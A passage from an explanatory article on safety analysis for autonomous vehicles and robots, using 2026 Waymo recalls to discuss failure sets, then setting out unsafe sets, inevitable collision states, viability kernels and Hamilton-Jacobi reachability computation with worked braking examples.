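Using a stand-in for the original harm can also distort the choice between two bad outcomes. If only near misses count as failures and an aircraft can no longer avoid one, avoiding the collision does not improve its result. Designers who use a stand-in therefore usually need to include the original harm in their analysis.

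### Waymo's recalls

Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, has repeatedly had to revise what its cars treat as unacceptable. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* explains that US law requires manufacturers to notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) when they find a safety-related defect, even if they have already fixed it. Waymo owns its cars, so a recall usually means new software or limits on where they drive. Waymo writes the recall reports that NHTSA publishes, so the explanations in them are the company's own.

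On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross and continued at reduced speed. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept the car away. Nobody was hurt. Waymo filed a recall of 3,791 vehicles on 6 May. The software apparently treated deep water as a reason to slow down when it should have treated it as forbidden. As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely.

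Waymo's recall over construction zones covered 3,871 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one event on 11 April and five on 19 April in which cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving and made operational changes. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the zone or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

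The company filed this recall with NHTSA on 17 June and resumed freeway driving from 25 June. The updated software improved recognition of construction zones and ranked them higher among freeway hazards. It also slowed the car whenever it detected that the car might be in one, instead of waiting until this was certain.

The problem returned in the autumn. Waymo's next filing described eight closed-lane events between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Two incidents prompted California's ban, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. On 5 November three cars entered a construction zone, and on 6 November a car tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing the traffic behind them, a manoeuvre called a traffic break.

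California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways on 11 November. Its statement, quoted in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones "where construction workers, vehicles and equipment are present". Waymo then suspended freeway service in other states. On 19 November it filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for police hand signals. Rivers reports that each covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet.

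Waymo replied that the construction-zone encounters on US 101 had not involved any injuries or collisions, and the DMV had not claimed otherwise in its statement. The company and the regulator were in effect using different failure sets. If *F* contains only collisions, none of the freeway events was a failure. The DMV's reasoning closely matches STPA's definition of a hazard, with the closed lane as the system state and the workers as the bad environment. By acting on it, the department treated driving in a closed lane as a failure in itself. Like the near miss in aviation, this stand-in for a collision has a drawback, because it also counts a car in a closed lane where nobody is working, but it lets the regulator act before a car hits a worker.

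An earlier recall makes it harder to dismiss the choice as a regulator's excessive caution. In December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 cars because some of them had stopped for a school bus and then driven on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) records 12 citations and no collisions. It also includes Waymo's argument that the sensors for detecting and avoiding pedestrians remained fully functional while the cars passed the bus. Waymo recalled the cars even though, if that argument is right, they may have been outside the unsafe set, because they could still have stopped for a child who stepped out. The cars drove on because the software determined that they were in the bus's way and ranked moving aside above staying put, which treated the ban on passing as a preference that courtesy could outweigh.

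Average crash rates give little information about such behaviour. Waymo claims far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports from its own analysis of federal data that the company's crash rate per million miles is falling. The NTSB, the federal accident investigator, is examining a January 2026 collision between a Waymo car and a child. But Waymo's cars drive only a tiny part of their miles in closed lanes, so they could behave badly in nearly every closed lane without much effect on the average.

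### An officer out of sight

The hand-signal recall did follow a collision. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that a Waymo car obeyed an officer directing traffic, and then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a car enthusiasts' summary of the filing, adds that the car stopped as directed on 8 May and crossing traffic then hid the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

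Just before it moved, the car could see an apparently clear junction and no officer. A car that had never received a signal could have had the same view and been free to go. If the state contains only what the sensors currently detect, the two cars are in the same state. A car therefore needs one bit of memory, which switches to 1 when an officer signals it to stop and back to 0 when an officer waves it on.

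The difficult part is deciding what else may switch the bit back. If nothing else can and the officer leaves without releasing the car, the car waits indefinitely. If the bit expires after 30 seconds, the car may set off while the officer is still hidden behind a lorry. A designer might accept a working traffic light or a remote operator's confirmation as a release, but either choice is a judgement about what ends an instruction.

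The instruction also gave information about the rest of the scene, since an officer who stops a car usually has a reason, such as a vehicle that the car cannot see. A designer could include disobedience in *F*, or could leave *F* unchanged and have the car infer from the signal that hidden traffic is likely. Inference is more flexible, for example when the car needs to move for an ambulance, but unlike an outright ban on disobedience, it relies on the car correctly estimating how likely the hidden traffic is.

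### Whether a failure set can be complete

In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan argues that driving is a social activity and that rules cover only part of it. For example, drivers behind a traffic break slow down to a temporary speed limit that no sign shows, even if they have never heard of the manoeuvre. Other cases include a person who is not a police officer waving a car through a red light, or a police diversion that leads onto a freeway where the car is not allowed to drive. Hogan writes that there are "a million more what-ifs", which companies will have to solve as they come up, "recall by recall".

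Regardless of the number of cases, engineers who check a machine's behaviour against *F* cannot learn from the test that *F* itself lacks something. A person has to look at a run that passed and object to it. The Phoenix cars entered closed lanes without any reported crash, so a test that counted only collisions would have passed them.

Defenders of failure sets can reply that a list of losses is much shorter and more stable than a list of situations. Every Waymo event described here threatened a loss on the handbook's original list, mainly injury or damage to a vehicle. The discoveries in 2026 were new states that lead to these familiar harms, and engineers can add such states to *F* after an incident, or compute them if the model is good enough. This is largely right, but a model that could predict every such state would have to include floodwater currents and workers hidden behind a truck.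 If *F* is kept short, the state and the dynamics have to be complete instead.

The recalls can also make incompleteness look like a bigger cause than it was. Engineers could have added a missing state to *F* in each case, but that would not always have been enough:

| Case | What went wrong | Would a longer failure set have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Flooded road | The car detected the water and only slowed down | Probably |
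| School buses | The software ranked moving aside above waiting | Only if the software had treated the rule as a hard requirement |
| Construction zones, spring | The car did not recognise the zone, or ranked other dangers above it | No, recognition also had to improve |
| Closed lanes, autumn | Similar entries recurred after the June update | No, Waymo already treated such entries as a defect |
| Officer's signal | The car moved off once it could no longer see the officer | No, the state needed memory |

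Only the flood is a clear case of a state that should have been in *F* and wasn't. The freeway and school-bus cases show that a car can still enter a failure state that has been correctly defined. By the autumn, Waymo had known for months that its cars must not drive into closed freeway lanes, but they still did. The DMV stressed that these events came after an earlier restriction and after Waymo's corrective actions. In November, NHTSA opened an inquiry into nearly 3,000 cars over school-bus violations, most of which happened after Waymo had deployed its fix, The Straits Times reports.

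These cases expose a weakness in the defenders' reply, since revision needs an incident first and can be slow. Waymo restricted driving near floods on the day it lost the car, but it finished the hand-signal update on 6 November, six months after the crash. Learning from incidents is acceptable only if the early ones are mild. Waymo's filings list at least 24 entries into closed freeway zones or lanes between April and November and report no collision in any of them, so the company had plenty of warning. A stand-in helps by turning a harmless entry into a recorded failure that somebody has to investigate. It cannot help with a danger nobody has thought of, and the first sign of such a danger may be a death.

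ISO 21448 addresses this by having manufacturers search for unknown hazardous situations before release and monitor vehicles in use. California responded by banning Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, which requires knowing where the cars perform badly but not why. The ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and, in CBS News' account, "other roadway situations". Waymo can test its cars against definitions of the first two, but somebody will have to decide which situations the last phrase includes.

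## The unsafe set

Once a designer has settled on a failure set *F*, the *unsafe set* *U* follows from the dynamics and the permitted disturbances. It contains every state from which no policy can guarantee to keep the system out of *F*. With *x*(*t*) for the state at time *t* after a start at *x*₀, the definition is:

*x*₀ ∈ *U* if, for every policy π, there are permitted disturbances and a time *t* ≥ 0 such that *x*(*t*) ∈ *F*.

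The complement of *U* is the *maximal safe set* *U*ᶜ. Negating the condition swaps "for every" and "there is":

*x*₀ ∈ *U*ᶜ if there is a policy π such that, for all permitted disturbances and all times *t* ≥ 0, *x*(*t*) ∉ *F*.

Qadri and colleagues define the pair this way. *F* lies inside *U* because the condition includes *t* = 0. A car that has already hit the wall is in *F* at time zero whatever policy it follows, so it is also in *U*.

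The order of the quantifiers matters because a single policy has to work against every permitted disturbance. A state is therefore unsafe even if each policy fails against a different disturbance. Suppose a cyclist just ahead of a car may swerve left or right, and the car has to pick a side before the cyclist moves. A driver who knew the cyclist's choice in advance could always pass on the other side. Without that knowledge, either side may be wrong, so the state is in *U*.

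A car in the unsafe set *U* may avoid a crash if the disturbances are milder than the worst case. Bad driving can still cause a crash from the safe set *U*ᶜ, because the definition only requires that some policy would have prevented it.

### Why "not failed" is not "safe"

Hsu and colleagues warn that the constraint set *F*ᶜ is not necessarily a safe set. For example, it includes the state in which the car is one metre from the wall and moving towards it at 20 m/s. The car has not crashed yet, but it certainly will.

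A controller might check only whether the next step would enter *F*. The car is 50 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, and the controller makes a decision every tenth of a second, so each step brings the car 2 metres closer. The next state is outside *F* each time, so the controller lets the car keep its speed until it is 2 metres away. The next distance is then 2 − 20 × 0.1 = 0, which is in *F*. The controller now has no permitted action, because in the step formulas braking lowers the speed only for later steps and doesn't change the distance covered in this one.

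*Safe Value Functions* (2021) makes the general point that a controller required only to stay outside the failure set at each step may eventually be unable to do so. The car, for example, had to start braking at least 23 metres earlier.

### The braking curve

A car that brakes at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* stops after *v*/*a* seconds. Its average speed on the way is *v*/2, so it covers *v*²/(2*a*) metres. On a straight road towards a wall, no policy does better than braking fully at once. Without disturbances, the unsafe set is therefore

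*U* = { (*s*, *v*) : *s* ≤ *v*²/(2*a*) },

where *s* is the distance to the wall and *v* is zero or more. With brakes that manage 8 m/s², the car needs 6.25 metres at 10 m/s, 25 metres at 20 m/s and 56.25 metres at 30 m/s. The drawing below samples the state space every 5 metres and every 5 m/s. The letter F marks states in *F*, U marks the rest of the unsafe set, and a dot marks a safe state.

```
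30 m/s  F U U U U U U U U U U U .
25 m/s  F U U U U U U U . . . . .
20 m/s  F U U U U U . . . . . . .
15 m/s  F U U . . . . . . . . . .
10 m/s  F U . . . . . . . . . . .
 5 m/s  F . . . . . . . . . . . .
 0 m/s  F . . . . . . . . . . . .
        0         25        50  60   distance to wall (m)
```

The boundary between the letters and the dots is half of a sideways parabola. The column of Fs is straight because touching the wall is a failure at any speed.

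The next table gives the room the car needs under other conditions. If its brakes take half a second to respond, the car travels another 0.5 × *v* metres before it starts to slow.

| Speed | Braking at 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² after a 0.5 s delay | 6 m/s² (wet road) | 4 m/s² (half the braking force) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 6.25 m | 11.25 m | 8.3 m | 12.5 m |
| 20 m/s | 25 m | 35 m | 33.3 m | 50 m |
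| 30 m/s | 56.25 m | 71.25 m | 75 m | 112.5 m |

The failure set *F* is *s* ≤ 0 in every column, but a state such as 40 metres at 20 m/s becomes unsafe when the car loses half its braking force.

The delay matters most at low speed. Below 8 m/s, the car travels farther waiting for the brakes than it does braking. The delay also means that the state has to include commands that have not yet taken effect. If two cars are both 30 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, the one whose driver pressed the pedal half a second ago will stop in time, and the one whose driver is only now pressing it will not.

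*The region of inevitable collision*, a section of LaValle's textbook on motion planning, gives the extreme case of a robotic vehicle travelling at 100 km/h, 2 metres from a large wall. With the brakes used here, it would need about 48 metres to stop, and it hits the wall after 0.07 seconds. LaValle then works through the simplest formal version, a point of mass 1 on a line that can push itself forwards or backwards with a force of at most 1. The point needs a distance of at least *v*²/2 to stop, so the unsafe region in front of an obstacle grows with the square of the speed. The region grows only on the side from which the point approaches, because a point that has passed the obstacle and is moving away is safe at any speed. At zero speed, the unsafe region is just the obstacle.

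### Steering and second obstacles

The square law applies only when the robot cannot go around the obstacle. LaValle notes that in two dimensions it can swerve to avoid small obstacles. As a rough calculation, suppose that a car on open ground can clear a pillar by moving 1.5 metres sideways, and that it can immediately accelerate sideways at 8 m/s². The swerve takes about 0.61 seconds, in which a car at 30 m/s covers about 18 metres, much less than the 56 metres it needs to stop. The distance needed to swerve grows in proportion to speed, while the stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so above roughly 10 m/s the car can still swerve around the pillar when it is too close to stop.

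A second obstacle can block this escape. Suppose one long barrier starts straight ahead of the car and runs off to the left, and another starts at the same point and runs off to the right. At 20 m/s and 20 metres away, the car can avoid either barrier alone by swerving 1.5 metres to the open side, which takes about 12 metres of forward travel. Together the barriers form a wall, which the car will hit because it needs 25 metres to stop. The state is therefore in the unsafe set of the pair, though it is not in the unsafe set of either barrier alone.

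*Avoiding Inevitable Collision States*, Bekris's survey of methods for robots that replan as they move, gives the general rule that the unsafe states for two obstacles are not simply the union of the unsafe states for each. Designers can, however, combine failure sets by union without any loss. Bekris describes one fast method that takes the union of the unsafe states anyway, so it can underestimate *U* by labeling unsafe states as safe.

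The shape of *U* can also differ greatly from that of the obstacles. LaValle imagines a small aeroplane that flies into a cave with a complicated network of corridors. Once inside, it may be unable to avoid a collision. If so, all the states inside the cave are unsafe, and so are the states outside from which it can no longer avoid flying in.

### Sets that a policy can keep the robot in

The definition of *U*ᶜ refers to all future times, which nobody can check one by one. Hsu and colleagues replace this with a condition on a single step. Let *f*(*x*, *u*, *d*) be the next state after state *x*, control *u* and disturbance *d*. A set Ω is *robustly controlled-invariant* if there is a policy π such that

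*f*(*x*, π(*x*), *d*) ∈ Ω for every *x* ∈ Ω and every permitted *d*.

From any state in Ω, the policy keeps the robot in Ω forever. If Ω also shares no state with *F*, the robot never fails, and Hsu and colleagues call Ω a *safe set*.

If the car braked fully, it would come to rest at a distance *s* − *v*²/(2*a*) from the wall. This quantity stays constant during full braking because the remaining distance and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate. A car that starts with *s* > *v*²/(2*a*) can therefore keep the inequality true until it stops. The states that satisfy the inequality form a safe set, which is all of *U*ᶜ.

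Smaller safe sets also exist. Stationary cars in front of the wall form one, with the policy of never moving. The states with *s* > *v*²/8 form another, with the policy of braking at only 4 m/s². The union of any two safe sets is also safe, because from each state the robot can follow the policy of a set that contains that state. There is therefore one largest safe set, which contains all the others, a property that *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) calls central.

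An engineer who treats everything outside a smaller safe set as unsafe has a conservative estimate of *U*. With the gentle-braking set, a car at 20 m/s has to start braking 50 metres from the wall instead of 25, which passengers would probably prefer. *Toward More Efficient Motion Planning with Differential Constraints* (Kalisiak, 2008) in effect points out that a state counts as safe even if only one sequence of actions avoids failure. Near the edge of the maximal safe set, the car has few such options. At 20 m/s and 25.1 metres from the wall, it can avoid a collision only by braking almost as hard as possible, almost immediately.

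A conservative overestimate of *U* rules out some good behaviour, but forbidding *U* itself does not. Qadri and colleagues prove that a robot's best policies are the same whether it must avoid *U* or only *F*. A policy that always avoids *F* never enters *U*, because from *U* the robot cannot avoid reaching *F*.

### One idea under several names

Researchers in different fields have described nearly the same set. Bekris lists three names from motion planning: obstacle shadows, regions of inevitable collision and inevitable collision states. LaValle and Kuffner used the term "region of inevitable collision". *Inevitable collision states* (Fraichard and Asama, 2004) gave the individual states their current name, often shortened to ICS.

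Jean-Pierre Aubin's *viability theory* studies whether a system can stay within a set of permitted states. The *viability kernel* is the set of all starting points from which it can do so forever. If the permitted set is *F*ᶜ, the viability kernel is the maximal safe set. Kalisiak compares the definitions and concludes that a state is an inevitable collision state exactly when it is not viable. *Safe Value Functions* calls the kernel's complement the "unviability kernel", but the term does not seem to be widely used.

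In reachability analysis, the usual name is the *backward reachable tube* of the failure set. The terms agree on the car and the wall, but the standard definitions behind them differ in several ways:

| Name | Does it include *F* itself? | What the robot chooses | Time horizon | Disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region of inevitable collision | Depends on the author | A sequence of actions, fixed in advance | Infinite | None |
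| Inevitable collision states | Depends on the author | A sequence of actions, fixed in advance | Infinite | None, though obstacles may move in a known way |
| Complement of the viability kernel | Yes | A sequence of actions, fixed in advance | Infinite | None |
| Backward reachable tube | Yes | A fixed sequence or a policy that reacts | Finite or infinite | None or worst case |

Whether to include *F* is mostly a matter of convention. LaValle's region of inevitable collision contains the obstacle, while Kalisiak uses the same name for collision-free states only. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, the inevitable collision states are likewise the part of *U* outside *F*.

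If the future is fully predictable, letting the robot react makes no difference, because it can work out in advance what its policy will do. With disturbances, it can make a very large difference. Suppose a small drone flies along a corridor 2 metres wide, and a draught may push it to either side at up to 0.1 m/s. If the drone has to fix its actions in advance, a steady 0.1 m/s draught to the left and one to the right lead to positions more than 2 metres apart after just over ten seconds. At least one of those positions is outside the corridor, so every state in the corridor is unsafe. A drone that watches its position and steers back towards the middle can stay in the corridor indefinitely. Definitions that allow disturbances therefore normally let the robot react.

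A finite horizon leaves out states from which failure is certain but happens after the horizon ends. A car 50 metres from the wall at 30 m/s hits it after 2.5 seconds even with full braking, so its state is in the three-second tube but not in the two-second one. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) defines the tube with a finite horizon and worst-case disturbances. If the failure set does not change over time, the tube grows towards the full unsafe set as the horizon lengthens. In this example, the car needs 3.75 seconds to stop from 30 m/s, so a horizon of that length includes every unsafe state at that speed or below.

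Allowing for disturbances also enlarges the unsafe set. A car 30 metres from the wall at 20 m/s is safe if the definition ignores disturbances, but unsafe if it allows for a wet road.

Reachability papers use the word "tube" for two different sets. *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (Chen, Herbert and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes the *minimal* tube from the *maximal* tube. The minimal tube contains the states from which every control leads into the target at some time within the horizon, and the maximal tube contains those from which at least one control does. The minimal tube is the right one when the target is an obstacle, and the maximal tube when it is a goal. A stationary car facing a wall is in the wall's maximal tube if the horizon is long enough, because it could drive into the wall. "Minimal" means that the control makes the tube as small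 as possible.

A backward reachable *set* contains only the states from which the system is in the target at exactly the end of the horizon. If a drone cannot avoid clipping a branch after one second and will be well past it after five, its current state is in the five-second tube but not the five-second set. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), an overview of the method, recommends tubes for safety analysis for this reason.

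### When "unsafe" means failed, and "failure" means doomed

Some papers call *F* itself the unsafe set. *Recurrent Control Barrier Functions* (2025) does this, then looks for the states from which the trajectory will end in *F* whatever the control. Others include doomed states in the failure set. In *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty*, Johansson, Lindmark and colleagues (2025) write that people often define a failure state to include "all states from which catastrophic failure is inevitable". "Safe" is ambiguous too. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* uses "safe region" for *F*ᶜ, which contains doomed states.

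An engineer who reads "unsafe set" as *U* when the author meant *F* may build a robot that avoids only *F*, and that robot will act too late, like the controller that looked one step ahead. The opposite mistake, using *U* as the failure set, does no such harm on the machine *U* was computed for. If the robot cannot avoid *U* from some state, it cannot avoid *F* from there either, so computing the unsafe set of *U* returns *U*.

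Labelling unsafe states as failures causes problems when the set is reused for another machine. A van that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 50 metres to stop from 20 m/s, so at that speed its unsafe set extends 50 metres from the wall. If a designer labels all those states as failures and reuses them for a car with twice the braking, the car must avoid the states between 25 and 50 metres, although it could stop from any of them. The label "failure" obscures the boundary's dependence on the van's brakes. When reading a paper, it is safest to identify a set by the quantifiers in its definition and ignore its name.

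### Trapped but not doomed

LaValle tests the definition on a car that can only drive forwards and has entered a dead-end alley. The car can stop and stay there without hitting anything, so it is not in the region of inevitable collision. It will collide if it keeps moving, and LaValle describes it as trapped.

This is the right result for most purposes, because *F* contains only collisions and the car can avoid those forever. But being in the maximal safe set does not guarantee that the car can do its job, and this one will never make another delivery. Kalisiak uses a wider notion, *goal-viability*, which counts a state as viable if the system can avoid failure forever or can reach its goal before it fails. The trapped car still qualifies because it can avoid failure forever. Excluding it requires a separate condition that the car can still reach its goal.

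Whether a machine in this alley is in *U* depends on how it can move and on what *F* includes. A vehicle that cannot stop, such as a fixed-wing aircraft, is in *U* as soon as it can no longer turn round. If the alley is a fire lane and *F* includes blocking it for more than 30 seconds, the stationary car is also in *U*, since it will enter *F* whether it waits or moves. A car with a reverse gear can back out, so it is not trapped and is not in *U*.

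### Fraichard's three criteria

Fraichard (2007), in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, turned the idea into a test for navigation software. To decide its next movement safely, Fraichard argued, a robot has to

1. consider its own dynamics,
2. consider the future behaviour of the objects around it, and
3. reason over an infinite time horizon, or at least until it reaches a goal state that is safe.

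Ignoring the first criterion leads to the one-step controller's mistake. For the second, Fraichard considers an object that moves towards the robot at speed *v*ᵦ. The robot then needs a distance of (*v* + *v*ᵦ)²/(2*a*). A car at 20 m/s needs 56.25 metres if the object approaches at 10 m/s, instead of 25 if the object is stationary, and it has to stop and then reverse at 10 m/s or faster. If the car cannot reverse or turn out of the way, and the object keeps coming, they will collide however far apart they start. The third criterion excludes software that looks only a few seconds ahead and accepts a state that leads to a collision later.

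Not all of these criteria apply in every case. According to Fraichard, a slow robot can ignore its dynamics, and a robot among stationary objects needs to look ahead only as far as its stopping time.

Fraichard then examined systems that had worked among people or in industry, and found that each broke at least one criterion:

- Automated forklifts and container carriers brake for an unexpected object but treat it as stationary, which breaks the second criterion. Fraichard notes that collisions "can (and do) happen".
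- The Nearness Diagram method, used by a tour-guide robot in a Toulouse museum, also treats moving objects as stationary.
- The Dynamic Window method, used by three other tour guides, only permits speeds from which the robot can stop before it hits something. It meets the first criterion but breaks the second.
- The Velocity Obstacle method, which steered an automated wheelchair through the concourse of the central station in Ulm, takes account of how objects move. It accepts any collision course on which the impact lies beyond a chosen time, which breaks the third.

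The tour guides and the wheelchair had nevertheless spent long periods in crowds without notable collisions. Fraichard offered the deliberately provocative explanation that the people had been avoiding the robots, and suggested that the robots could have collided with blind people. The paper reports no experiment to test this conjecture. The violations are easier to establish, because they follow from the way each method models the world. Bekris also cites later experiments in which methods that avoid inevitable collision states had practical advantages over other schemes.

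The criteria are hard to meet in full because they require knowing what everything nearby will do for as long as the robot is moving. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* states that it is not possible in general to ensure safety forever among moving obstacles, but does so in two special cases. In a later article for the magazine *ERCIM News*, Fraichard explained that if a robot allows for every movement nearby objects could make, the area they might occupy grows until it covers every position and no safe choice remains. The set *U* then contains the whole state space.

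Fraichard responded by weakening the requirement until a robot could guarantee it: "Better guarantee less than guarantee nothing." *Passive motion safety* requires only that the robot be at rest if a collision happens. This shrinks the failure set to collisions that happen while the robot is moving, leaving out those in which something runs into it after it has stopped. Stopping in time is then always enough, so the unsafe set no longer fills the state space. If every moving object met the same requirement, there would be no collisions.

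## Computing the unsafe set

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* computes *U* by giving each state a number that is negative exactly when the state is unsafe. A computer can do this almost exactly for a machine with a handful of state variables. For machines with more state variables, engineers have to estimate *U*, and the estimate may be too large or too small.

### The value function

The margin function *g* measures how far a state is from failure at this moment. The *value function* *V* measures how close to failure the system will ever come if the robot acts as safely as it can:

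*V*(*x*) = max over policies π of [ min over times *t* ≥ 0 of *g*(*x*(*t*)) ], with *x*(0) = *x*.

Each policy produces a trajectory with some smallest margin, and *V* is the largest of these. If *V* is negative, every policy leads the system into *F*, so the state is in *U*. Otherwise, some policy keeps the system out of *F* forever. When disturbances act on the system, the inner minimum is also taken over them, so *V* reflects the worst case.

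For the car and the wall, the margin *g* is the distance *s* and the best policy is full braking, so *V* = *s* − *v*²/(2*a*). At 50 metres and 20 m/s, with braking at 8 m/s², *V* is 25 metres. At 1 metre and the same speed, it is −24 metres, because the model lets the car continue past the wall until it stops. *V* is never larger than *g*, because the present moment is one of the times considered.

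Rufus Isaacs, who worked on pursuit games at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and 1960s, explained why a robot that only needs to avoid failure can optimize a number instead. As Hsu and colleagues recount, a player who maximizes its minimum distance from a pursuer is also playing the best strategy for not getting caught.

### One step at a time

The smallest margin of a whole trajectory is the smaller of two numbers: the margin now, and the smallest margin from the next state onwards. The robot controls only the second, through its choice of action. With *f*(*x*, *u*) for the next state, this gives the *safety Bellman equation*, here in the form without disturbances that *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) uses:

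*V*(*x*) = min{ *g*(*x*), max over actions *u* of *V*(*f*(*x*, *u*)) }

*V* appears on both sides, so a computer solves the equation by repetition. It starts with *V*₀ = *g* and computes each new version from the previous one:

*V*ₖ₊₁(*x*) = min{ *g*(*x*), max over *u* of *V*ₖ(*f*(*x*, *u*)) }

After *k* passes, *V*ₖ(*x*) is the largest achievable minimum margin over the next *k* steps, so the states where it is negative form the *k*-step backward reachable tube of *F*. Hsu and colleagues note that *V* typically stops changing after finitely many passes, and the tube is then the whole unsafe set. The final *V* also gives a policy, since the safest action in any state is the one that leads to the next state with the highest *V*.

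### A case by hand

The car drives toward the wall on a road divided into cells. Its distance *d* from the wall is 1 to 6 cells, and its speed *v* is 0 to 3 cells per step. In each step the driver changes the speed by at most 1, and the car then moves forward by the new speed. The car fails when *d* ≤ 0. A suitable margin is *d* − 1, the number of empty cells between the car and the wall, which is negative exactly when the car has failed.

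Nothing changes at speeds 0 and 1, because the car can be at rest before it moves again. The interesting states are the fast ones near the wall:

| State (*d*, *v*) | Start | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| (2, 2) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 3) | 0 | −2 | −3 | −3 |
| (2, 3) | 1 | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| (3, 3) | 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| (4, 3) | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Take (3, 3). The best action is to brake to speed 2, which moves the car two cells to (1, 2). That state begins with a margin of 0, so the first pass gives (3, 3) the value min{2, 0} = 0, which is not negative. The same pass lowers (1, 2) to −1, because even a car that brakes to speed 1 moves into the wall from there. The second pass picks this up and gives (3, 3) the value −1. The first pass has thus marked (1, 2), (1, 3) and (2, 3), the second adds (3, 3), and the third changes nothing, so the calculation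 is finished. These are the final values:

```
speed 3   -3  -2  -1   0   1   2
speed 2   -1   0   1   2   3   4
speed 1    0   1   2   3   4   5
speed 0    0   1   2   3   4   5
           1   2   3   4   5   6   distance to wall (cells)
```

The driver can read the safest action from this table. At (6, 3), the car has to brake at once, even though there are five empty cells in front of it. Braking leads to (4, 2), with value 2, but holding the speed leads to (3, 3), with value −1. At (6, 2), braking is still the safest action, but only accelerating is unsafe, so the driver may also hold the speed.

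### Continuous motion

Real cars do not move in cells. As the time step shrinks to zero, the Bellman equation becomes a differential equation of the type that gives the method its name:

min{ *g*(*x*) − *V*(*x*, *t*), ∂*V*/∂*t* + max over *u* of ∇*V* · *f*(*x*, *u*) } = 0, with *V* = *g* at the end of the horizon.

Here *f* is the rate at which the state changes, and ∇*V* · *f* is the rate at which *V* changes as the state moves. For the braking car this rate is −*v* + *uv*/8. Full braking makes it zero, so *V* stays constant. When the car is travelling at 20 m/s, *V* falls at 10 m/s if the car brakes at 4 m/s² and at 20 m/s if it coasts.

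The other term, *g* − *V*, applies when the margin is about to grow, as when the car backs away from the wall. The present margin is then the smallest, and a larger margin later does not change that. *HJ reachability*, a chapter of an online textbook on control, describes this as "freezing" *V*. The chapter also explains why the safest action is usually an extreme one. If the action's effect on the dynamics is proportional to its size, as with braking here, *V* changes fastest at one end of the permitted range, and the calculation does not penalize effort.

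### What a grid costs

The standard software stores *V* on a grid of points spread over the state space and updates every point in each pass. With 200 points per variable and four bytes per value, a system with three variables needs 8 million points (32 megabytes), and one with six needs 6.4 × 10¹³ points (256 terabytes). A drone model with 13 variables would need about 8 × 10²⁹ points. Control theorists call this exponential growth the *curse of dimensionality*, and Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six continuous variables.

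A good choice of variables can delay the point at which the grid becomes too large to compute. Two aircraft at the same altitude have six variables, two position coordinates and a heading for each, but whether they collide depends only on their relative position and heading, which takes three. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) uses this reduction to compute a reference solution on a grid of 81 × 81 × 81 points, about half a million. The six-variable version would need 280 billion points at the same resolution.

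Some systems also split into parts that a computer can solve separately and recombine without error. The overview *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* reports exact results of this kind for a drone model with ten variables. If one part depends on a variable it does not include, engineers can treat that variable as a disturbance. The computation then assumes the variable takes its worst value at every moment, so the result includes all of *U* and some safe states.

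### Too large or too small

A conservative estimate of *U* includes some safe states, and an optimistic one omits some unsafe states. Suppose the car's brakes can slow it at 8 m/s², but the engineer computing *U* uses a figure that is off by 1 m/s². The car drives at 20 m/s and brakes fully when it reaches the edge of the estimated set.

- If the engineer assumed 7 m/s², the car brakes 28.6 metres from the wall and stops 3.6 metres short.
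- If the engineer assumed 9 m/s², the car brakes 22.2 metres from the wall and hits it at 6.7 m/s.

The car also gets no warning of the optimistic error. By the time it should first brake according to its estimate, it has already travelled almost three metres inside the real unsafe set, and by the definition of *U* no action can then guarantee that it avoids failure.

Conservative errors reduce performance and can make the machine useless. If a car is assumed to brake at only 1 m/s², it must allow 200 metres to stop from 20 m/s. On a street where it can see 50 metres ahead, it could never drive faster than 10 m/s.

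An engineer who has to choose should accept some conservative error but no optimistic error, then work to reduce the conservative error. Overall accuracy does not help with this choice because it counts both kinds of error equally.

The hand calculation underestimates the stopping distance because the car slows down before it moves in each step. From speed 3 it covers 2 + 1 = 3 cells before it stops, while a car that brakes smoothly at the same rate covers 4.5. The calculation is therefore optimistic about (4, 3), which it marks as safe. If the car moved first and slowed down afterwards, it would cover 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 cells, and the calculation would be conservative, marking every state with speed 3 in the table as unsafe.

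### States that a backup policy can rescue

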